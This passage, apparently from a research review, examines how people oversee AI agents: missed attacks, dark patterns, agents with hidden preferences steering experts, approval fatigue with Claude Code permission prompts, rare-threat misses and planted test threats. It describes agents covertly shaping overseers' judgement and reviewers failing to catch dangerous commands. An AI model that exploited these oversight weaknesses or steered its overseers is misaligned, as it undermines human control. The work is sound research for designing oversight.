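Warnings may backfire on people who miss the attack. In the two groups with stronger warnings, participants who noticed nothing often reported trusting AI systems more at the end than at the beginning. One IT professional said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". It is unknown whether these people go on to check less.

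Li and colleagues are more hopeful that people can learn from experience. In the same two groups, over 90% of those who perceived an attack said they would be more cautious in future, and they propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which people can safely be fooled. But participants stated this intention minutes after a survey had revealed the attacks, most of them had caught something rather than been fooled by the agent, and nobody tested them again. Participants who described themselves as careful checkers at the start also perceived no more attacks than the others, which is a reason to doubt that intending to be cautious helps.

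### Overseeing an agent on a manipulative website

Deception can also come from the website an agent is using. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 tasks on mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Participants did eight tasks alone and watched over Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks through websites for its user, on the other eight. The researchers didn't tell them about the dark patterns. Participants watched recordings of Operator, so the researchers counted letting the video run as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

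Participants avoided an average of 72% of the 16 patterns when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show that avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four where everyone already succeeded, and fell in two.

Operator itself may account for much of this improvement. When Tang and colleagues ran it without a person overseeing it, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, an overseer could succeed in 11 tasks by doing nothing. The other five tasks test oversight better because Operator left the decision to the person.

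| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced sharing of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The average for these five rises from 33% to 54%. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine percentage points, but the overall direction is encouraging. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it. They also often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a dark pattern they had not noticed.

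Participants seem to have noticed manipulation less often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. The study was small, so the gap could be due to chance, but the interviews support the same conclusion. Four people said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent acted as it did. This resembles the tunnelling in HAT-Lab, except that here the agent's choices narrowed what people looked at, even though their only job was to watch the agent.

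### Experts and an agent with a hidden preference

An agent can steer its user without lying. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, which Anthropic published on 27 October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code for a statistical task. All of the analysts had experience inferring cause and effect from data, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. This involved four choices, each between two defensible methods, such as whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost.

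The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains that a coin toss secretly decided which method each agent would argue for. The agents were told not to misrepresent the data and to give way if the evidence went against them. Without any influence, analysts would have sided with the agent about half the time, but they did so in 86% of choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives a range from 81% for the scope of the evaluation to 92% for the measure of productivity.

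Few people seem to have realised how much the agent had influenced them. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% attributed them to the agent. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these people about as much as those who credited the agent.

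Both methods were sound, so the experiment doesn't show experts making mistakes. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, people can follow a convincing argument without giving up their own judgement. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary work. It was smaller for the final recommendation, where the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to go by. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it didn't. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, this effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069, one-tailed).

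A reviewer who has worked alongside an agent may no longer provide an independent check on it, and may not know this, which is a problem for human oversight. Forming an opinion first seems to help a little. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in only 6% when it agreed. To account for the 86%, the agent must have changed about three quarters of all the choices that would otherwise have gone the other way, so analysts who had stated a preference held out somewhat more often than the rest. They may simply have been more opinionated. But one remedy the researchers propose, according to Mediafax, is to ask for the specialist's view before the agent gives its own.

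## Why scrutiny falls as approvals accumulate

Reviewers can become less careful without any persuasion from the agent. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers call this *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

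At least three processes, which psychologists have studied separately, could reduce scrutiny as approvals accumulate. In a *vigilance decrement*, people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. *Habituation* is a weakening response to something a person has seen many times. All three could affect the same reviewer at once, but they don't have the same remedy. For example, rest might restore a tired reviewer's attention without changing how much they trust the agent.

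### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock. Its hand moved in regular steps but occasionally jumped twice as far, about 12 times per half-hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Participants watched for up to two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. If the hand moved once a second, fewer than 1% of its movements were double jumps.

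*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break or with feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

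Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what changes during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers' criterion rose, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a signal. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell, meaning watchers became worse at telling signals from everything else. In 1977, Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed dozens of experiments and found that the criterion rose consistently. Sensitivity often didn't change, and where it fell significantly, it fell by around 20%.

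See and colleagues challenged this view in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 conditions. For each condition, they took the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by a measure of how much the scores varied. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. They concluded that watchers lose sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks than researchers had believed.

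Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that a rising criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. If a watcher who almost never raises false alarms becomes more reluctant to respond, detections fall but false alarms can barely fall further. The formula for d′ then gives a lower sensitivity. To avoid this problem, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words, and gave one group some near misses, the names of animals without four legs. When they compared only the targets with these near misses, the criterion still rose over time but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had serious methodological problems, and according to the history, it also ignored large parts of the literature.

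The newest results are also mixed on whether sensitivity falls. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether each image in a continuous stream appeared for a short or a long time. Their criterion rose, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people did a similar task but responded only to images shown for a long time. Their criterion rose and their sensitivity fell. The rise in criterion is therefore well established, but the loss of sensitivity may depend on the task.

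The rising criterion may also be a reasonable adjustment. People may begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. A reviewer who has seen fifty safe commands likewise has real evidence that dangerous ones are rare, even if knowing this makes the reviewer more likely to approve a dangerous command when one appears.

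### Automation complacency

A person reviewing a coding agent watches a machine that is usually right. That job is closer to the one Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) than to the job of a radar operator, who searches for signals unaided.

Participants worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to catch any fault the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for some participants and at about 56% for others, while for the rest it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

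People caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. The variable system was no more reliable overall. People seem to have kept checking it because they couldn't decide how much to trust it.

The result depended on how busy people were. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, with no steering or fuel to manage. They detected failures well whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This suggests that complacency is partly a decision about where to direct attention, and that people with several tasks shift it away from the one the automation seems to be handling well.

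A developer using a coding agent is in much the same position as the busy participants. Their main job is to get the software working, and the permission prompts interrupt it.

The comparison is limited because the flight automation failed often enough for participants to see it fail. Even the better version missed one fault in eight. An agent may propose hundreds of safe commands before its first dangerous one, so its reviewer has much more reason to trust it and much less practice at catching dangerous commands.

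### Habituation to security warnings

Familiarity alone can make people stop noticing a message, even without tiredness or trust. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and their colleagues have studied this with computer security warnings, which, like permission prompts, interrupt people's work and require a decision.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in visual processing regions dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling with further repetitions.

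In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) simultaneously recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their own phones heeded privacy permission warnings less and less.

The field experiment is the most relevant evidence on permission prompts because it measured what people did. Participants became more willing to accept permissions that the warnings gave them reason to refuse. A weaker brain response to a familiar picture, by contrast, could just mean that the person recognises the picture faster.

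People probably habituate more easily to coding agents' permission prompts than to these warnings. A good security warning appears when something looks suspicious, so seeing one is evidence of a problem. When a permission prompt appears for almost every command, reviewers have to read it to learn whether anything is wrong, and the part that matters may be a few characters in a box that otherwise looks the same every time.

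### What could explain the fall from 17% to 5%

All three processes predict that Anthropic's testers would catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session. They differ in what drives the decline.

| Process | What drives the decline | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | A break, or feedback |
| Automation complacency | The agent's record of safe actions | Visible failures, or fewer competing tasks |
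| Habituation | Repeated exposure to the same prompt | Time away, or a prompt that looks different |

In the experiment, these causes increased together. A tester on the fiftieth prompt had worked longer, seen more safe actions and looked at the same dialog more often than one on the fifth. Anthropic reports catch rates by the number of earlier prompts, so these figures do not separate the three causes.

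The classic vigilance decrement is probably the weakest fit. Mackworth's double jump was over in an instant, whereas a dangerous command stays on the screen until someone answers the prompt. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that there was no decline when signals remained in view. But another early theory held that watchers sometimes stop attending to the display altogether, and a tester who approved without reading would miss a dangerous command however long it stayed there.

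Habituation fits the set-up closely, because Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt that testers had already seen many times. It could also help explain why the catch rate was so low from the start. If attention drops as early as the second exposure, testers may have lost most of it before the "early" commands appeared. Complacency fits too, since the testers had a coding task to finish and the agent kept proposing reasonable actions. Testers may also simply have been in a hurry near the end of a paid session.

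It seems unlikely that people missed more of the late commands because those commands were harder to recognise. If they were, the block rate of Anthropic's automated reviewer should have fallen too, but Anthropic reports that it stayed flat regardless of session length. This isn't conclusive, because software and people may find different commands difficult.

The late group may also have consisted of different people. Suppose half of all testers are careful and block 31% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and block 3%, and these rates stay the same throughout a session. An even mix would block 17%. If hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late rate would be lower even if no tester became less careful. For it to fall to 5%, careful testers would have to make up only about 7% of the late group. Such an extreme shift seems unlikely, but a milder one could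 account for part of the fall. Anthropic gives no breakdown of who had long sessions, so readers can't check whether this happened.

If the same people did change, they may have needed stronger suspicion before blocking a command (a higher criterion) or become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones (lower sensitivity). The table shows both cases, assuming testers blocked 3% of safe commands early in a session.

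| | Catch rate | False block rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Late, if testers only became less willing to block | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Late, if they blocked safe commands as often as before | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Anthropic could distinguish the two cases by publishing separate false block rates for early and late prompts. But if the rates were as low as 0.5%, the measurement problem that Thomson and colleagues described would arise again.

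Separating the three processes would take a different experiment. One group could see fifty prompts in ten minutes and another the same number over two hours, to distinguish the effect of repetition from that of time on watch. Having the agent make obvious mistakes along the way would show how much of the decline in scrutiny depends on its record. No published study has done this with permission prompts.

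### Approval rates in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, the most widely quoted sign of approval fatigue is how often people approve an agent's requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. But the company hasn't said whether it calculated both figures in the same way, and the users, models and permission settings all changed in between.

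Anthropic argues that an approval rate this high suggests many users are clicking reflexively, while accepting that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The second point takes away much of the force of the first. If p is the threat rate, H the catch rate and F the false block rate, then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - pH - (1-p)F$$

A reviewer who sees 10,000 prompts, 10 of them threats, and blocks 3% of the safe commands will approve 96.9% of the prompts if they catch every threat and 97.0% if they catch none.

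Some evidence suggests that even careful reviewers would approve nearly every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified nearly a million actions taken through the company's programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A reviewer who cared only about irreversible damage could approve more than 99% of such actions without making a mistake. The figure is only a rough guide, because those agents do many kinds of work besides coding and the rating is a model's judgement.

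Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. Anthropic offers this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands, which is likely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, and a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command that lists files. The difference therefore doesn't mean that people reject too few commands.

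#### Rules that remove the prompt

The settings people choose are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a program such as Python, though it isn't entirely clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those with a rule.

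A rule that lets an agent run any Python code is, in practice, hardly narrower than a rule that lets it run everything. Python can delete files, read passwords and send data over the internet, so the agent can do nearly anything the user can. Someone who adds the rule to avoid approving each test script also approves, in advance, any harmful script the agent might write.

62% of users had at some point switched on the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That includes people who did so only once, perhaps in a disposable environment where it was safe. Still, catch rates measured on prompts overstate the protection people get in practice, because a reviewer can't catch a dangerous command that runs without a prompt.

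#### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The study of agent autonomy shows how these habits change with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

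Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the change less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still went uninterrupted.

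The most common reason people interrupted an agent was to give it missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The published reasons don't include stopping a harmful action, although the list isn't exhaustive and some corrections may have prevented harm. These interruptions show that people were paying attention to the work, but not that they would notice a threat. They would also have to act quickly, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and an interruption can't restore a file the agent has already permanently deleted.

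Experience may not explain the difference between new and heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that much may have preferred to work without approval prompts from the start. Anthropic also notes that heavy users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that new users approve actions one by one partly because that is the default setting.

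Trusting the agent more can also be reasonable. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. People who check a better agent less often might miss the same number of threats in total, or fewer. Nobody counted the threats, so we can't tell from the data whether this happened.

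### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each approval makes the next one less careful, sending a reviewer more prompts has a cost beyond the time it takes. Turan put this idea into a simple model, which he credits largely to earlier work on a system called FALCON. The model gives the probability r that a reviewer catches a threat after n reviews:

$$r(n) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, n - C)\bigr)$$

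C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. After that, their reliability, or chance of catching a threat, falls by s with every review until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan set s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every threat up to the 25th review. At the 40th, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.7. From the 65th onwards it stays at 0.2, so the reviewer misses four threats in five on average.

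Suppose an agent takes 125 actions in a day, with threats spread evenly among them. A reviewer who sees all 125 has an average reliability of about 48%, so they catch about 48% of the threats. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 50 actions, which include 80% of the threats, and lets the rest run. The reviewer is much fresher, with an average reliability of 87%, and catches 0.80 × 0.87, or about 70% of all threats. The filter therefore improves safety even though a fifth of the threats run without review.

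It works only because the filter is good. If it picked the 50 actions at random, they would include 40% of the threats, and the reviewer would catch about 35% of the total, which is worse than checking everything. To break even in this example, the filter has to include at least 56% of the threats among the actions it sends. **Showing a reviewer less helps only if what is left out is mostly safe.**

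Turan ran the model on his set of 125 coding-agent actions, using a language model to score the risk of each. He then varied how many actions went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Threats missed at that share | Threats missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

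Sending every action to a person for review was worse in each case. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking.

This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan says that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires in this way, and that he assumed the shape of the decline. The model leaves out recovery, although Mackworth's watchers improved after a rest and attention to security warnings partly returned overnight. It doesn't distinguish between tiredness, trust and familiarity, so it can't show whether a break would restore the reviewer's capacity.

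The biggest difference from the experimental evidence is that Turan assumes a fresh reviewer catches every threat, which he acknowledges is optimistic. If the reviewer in the worked example instead performed like Anthropic's testers, they would catch 17% of threats for the first 25 reviews, with the rate falling steadily to 5% by the 50th and staying there. They would then catch about 9% of the threats when reviewing all 125 actions, and about 11% with the good filter. Fewer prompts would still be slightly safer, but roughly nine in ten threats would get through either way.

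## Why rare threats are missed more often

Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't fully explain the misses. Another likely reason is that threats are rare. In many kinds of search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are rested and can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

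### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects, much like an X-ray of a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered, whereas the double jumps in Mackworth's clock test were brief.

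Rarity and fatigue are hard to separate in such an experiment, because people must view many pictures to see even a few rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that separates them better. In that experiment, 39 students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, in 21 blocks of 48 images. Cancerous cells made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each block. The students knew the percentage, and the blocks came in random order, so they were about equally tired in all three kinds of block. They still missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer, and they also raised fewer false alarms.

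Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

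The radiologists also wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, with a criterion about 0.4 higher in the clinic. The radiologists seem to have been both less willing to flag a case in the clinic and worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue there. But the share of cancers was not the only difference between the settings, because everyone in the laboratory knew it was a study.

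*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews research in which people consistently needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare (a higher criterion), but did not consistently get worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity). Searchers also tend to give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. In some simple tasks, they answer "absent" out of habit, and letting them correct their last answer eliminates the extra misses, but this doesn't work in harder tasks. By analogy, an "Are you sure?" step might help a reviewer who approved a command too quickly, but not one who read it and thought it was fine.

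The effect of rarity isn't perfectly separate from fatigue. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, rarity causes some misses by making the job dull, and the dullness probably gets worse as a session goes on.

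### Very rare items and rare email attacks

Few laboratories can test threats that appear in much less than 1% of cases, because participants would need to make thousands of decisions. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

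These figures concern how rare each forbidden item was, not how rare forbidden items were overall. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly sees risky deletions might stay alert to them but still miss the first command that changes where packages come from. Rarity may not have caused all of the difference, because the game's item frequencies weren't assigned at random and some rare items may have been harder to recognise.

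*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is a closer comparison to reviewing commands because its task involved reading rather than searching a picture. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 emails) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy again fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer.

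As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The total number of misses can still fall. In 1,000 pictures from the tool search, people would miss 35 of 500 tools at the 50% rate and 3 of 10 at the 1% rate. An automated filter that makes threats much rarer can therefore improve safety, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of the threats that get past it.

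No known study has varied the threat rate while people reviewed an agent's actions. The closest studies of AI output did not vary the rate either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in AI-drafted financial briefs, but another AI model reviewed them, so the test does not directly measure how well people catch errors.

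The effect does not always occur. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the effect with an opposite one, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare. Reviewers might do this with a vague category such as overreach, and start to block actions they would once have allowed. They seem less likely to do it with a clear-cut category, such as commands that wipe a disk.

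### When approving almost everything makes sense

A reviewer who becomes less suspicious when threats are rare may be reasoning correctly. Suppose that 20% of threats and 1% of safe actions include a command that sends a file to an unfamiliar server. The command is 20 times as likely to appear in a threat as in a safe action, so its *likelihood ratio* is 20. If 34% of all actions are threats, as in the Scale X game, an action with this command has a 91% chance of being a threat. If 0.1% are threats, the chance is only 2%.

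To minimise the total cost of errors, a reviewer should block when the expected cost of approving exceeds the expected cost of blocking. With threat rate p, that means blocking when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false block}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The first factor is about 1.9 when p is 34% and 999 when p is 0.1%. If a miss and a false block are equally bad, a reviewer at the lower rate should block only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from a threat as from a safe action. Very few commands provide evidence that strong. The cut-off falls to 1 only if a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false block.

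A miss can be a thousand times worse than a false block. If a false block wastes half a minute, a miss that much worse wastes a little over eight hours. A leaked password or a deleted database can easily do more harm than that, though an unnecessary change to a settings file usually does much less.

The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a d′ of 1.25, the same as invented reviewers A and B earlier. (In the bell-curve model, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the cut-off divided by d′.)

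| Threat rate | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Best catch rate | Resulting false block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 73% | 27% |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block, the ratio Turan used, this reviewer would minimize total harm by letting through 96% of rare threats, so urging them to be stricter would increase it. Better information would help far more. With a d′ of 3 and the same ratio, the best policy catches 69% of threats and blocks only 0.6% of safe actions.

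The formula gives the cut-off that would minimise expected harm, but people adjust theirs much less than it requires. Half the mammograms showed cancer in the laboratory session, compared with about 1% in the clinic. If the consequences of each kind of error stay the same, the best cut-off is 99 times as high in the clinic. The error rates that Evans and colleagues report imply that the radiologists' cut-off only about doubled. Evans and colleagues consider caution about rare events sensible in most of life but possibly harmful in medical screening, where a miss can be fatal.

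### The burden of false blocks

Suppose a reviewer stays as suspicious as in a test full of threats, blocking 66% of threats and 20% of safe actions no matter how rare threats are.

| | 1,000 actions, 34% threats | 10,000 actions, 0.1% threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 340 | 10 |
| Threats blocked | 224 | About 7 |
| Safe actions blocked | 132 | 1,998 |
| All blocks | 356 | About 2,005 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 63% | 0.3% |

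The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. But at the lower threat rate, the reviewer blocks about 300 actions for each threat caught, and at half a minute each, the false blocks take almost 17 hours in total. The reviewer would also learn that their suspicions are nearly always wrong, and few people would keep blocking a fifth of an agent's work under those conditions.

At a 0.1% threat rate, the reviewer could block no more than about one safe action in 1,500 if at least half of the blocks were to be correct. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If 0.1% of all prompts involved threats, at least 29 of every 30 rejections would be of safe actions, even if users caught every threat. Many of those rejections may still be useful, since people also reject commands that are safe but unhelpful.

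### What this means for the experiments

**When threats are common in an experiment, the catch rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work.** This applies to the game's 66.3% and to the results of Yan and of Hossain and colleagues. The false block rates probably don't apply to ordinary work either, because people who expect threats also block more safe actions. Comparisons between kinds of threat within one study should be more reliable, because a kind that is harder to catch when threats are common is probably still harder to catch when they are rare.

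In the tool search, the miss rate rose by about 13 or 14 percentage points for each tenfold drop in frequency. If the same held for the game, a very rough guess is that its players would catch about half of the threats at a 2% threat rate and about a third at 0.1%. Both catch rates would still be far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that the lack of a warning, the competing task or the low stakes also mattered. However, the miss rate could rise much faster for commands, as it did for the rarest items in Airport Scanner.

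Anthropic's sessions, with one threat each, are closer to ordinary work because nothing earlier in the session had led testers to expect danger. But even one threat after 50 prompts is a rate of about 2%, 20 times the 0.1% assumed here. A session also can't reproduce months of harmless prompts, though some testers may already have had that experience.

### Planted test threats

One remedy, used in airports, is to make threats seem more common. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), airports use the system to train and monitor screeners, who have to retrain if their monthly results fall below a standard.

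Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the system are classified. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some of the inserted images look artificial, which could teach screeners to recognize inserted images rather than threats.

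Laboratory studies show more clearly that planted targets can help. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described by Chen and Howe, people searched 1,000 X-ray images, 2% of which had a target. The researchers added ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in these bursts had a target, and people were told whether they were right. People then missed rare targets about as often as common ones, but false alarms rose and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. Later studies of cytologists and baggage screeners found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

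Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets instead. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a rare T or O among similar letters, with 50 planted targets added to 150 ordinary displays. Most of the planted targets were the same letter, and students found 78.9% of the ordinary targets with that letter, up from 70.5% without planting. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been due to chance. In another experiment, planting did not improve detection of a letter that was never planted. False alarms stayed very rare throughout, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it.

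This is a serious limitation for agents, whose threats vary much more than two letters do. Planting obvious deletion commands might make reviewers better at catching deletions without helping them notice a package with a misleading name. Becker and colleagues think varied examples might help people detect a whole category, such as weapons, but haven't tested this.

Planted threats can also just make people more suspicious of everything. Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% and told participants about the change. Hits and false alarms both rose, but sensitivity was not convincingly better than when two people checked each image, so they advised against a clinical trial. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people label blood cells. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images but raised their share of the test images, on which people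 got feedback, from 20% to 50%. People then missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

Planting fake threats doesn't change how many real ones there are, so the extra suspicion it creates is worthwhile only if misses do enough harm. Reviewing the fake threats also takes time. To raise a threat rate of 0.1% to 10%, a company would have to add about 110 fake threats to every 1,000 real prompts. Nine would raise it to about 1%, but the laboratory studies planted far more, so it is unclear whether so few would help.

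No known study has tested whether planting threats helps people catch real ones when they approve an agent's actions. Anthropic planted one, but only to measure how often people caught it. The Scale X game resembles a burst because its threats are frequent and its feedback is instant, but nobody has tested whether playing it makes people approve real commands more carefully.

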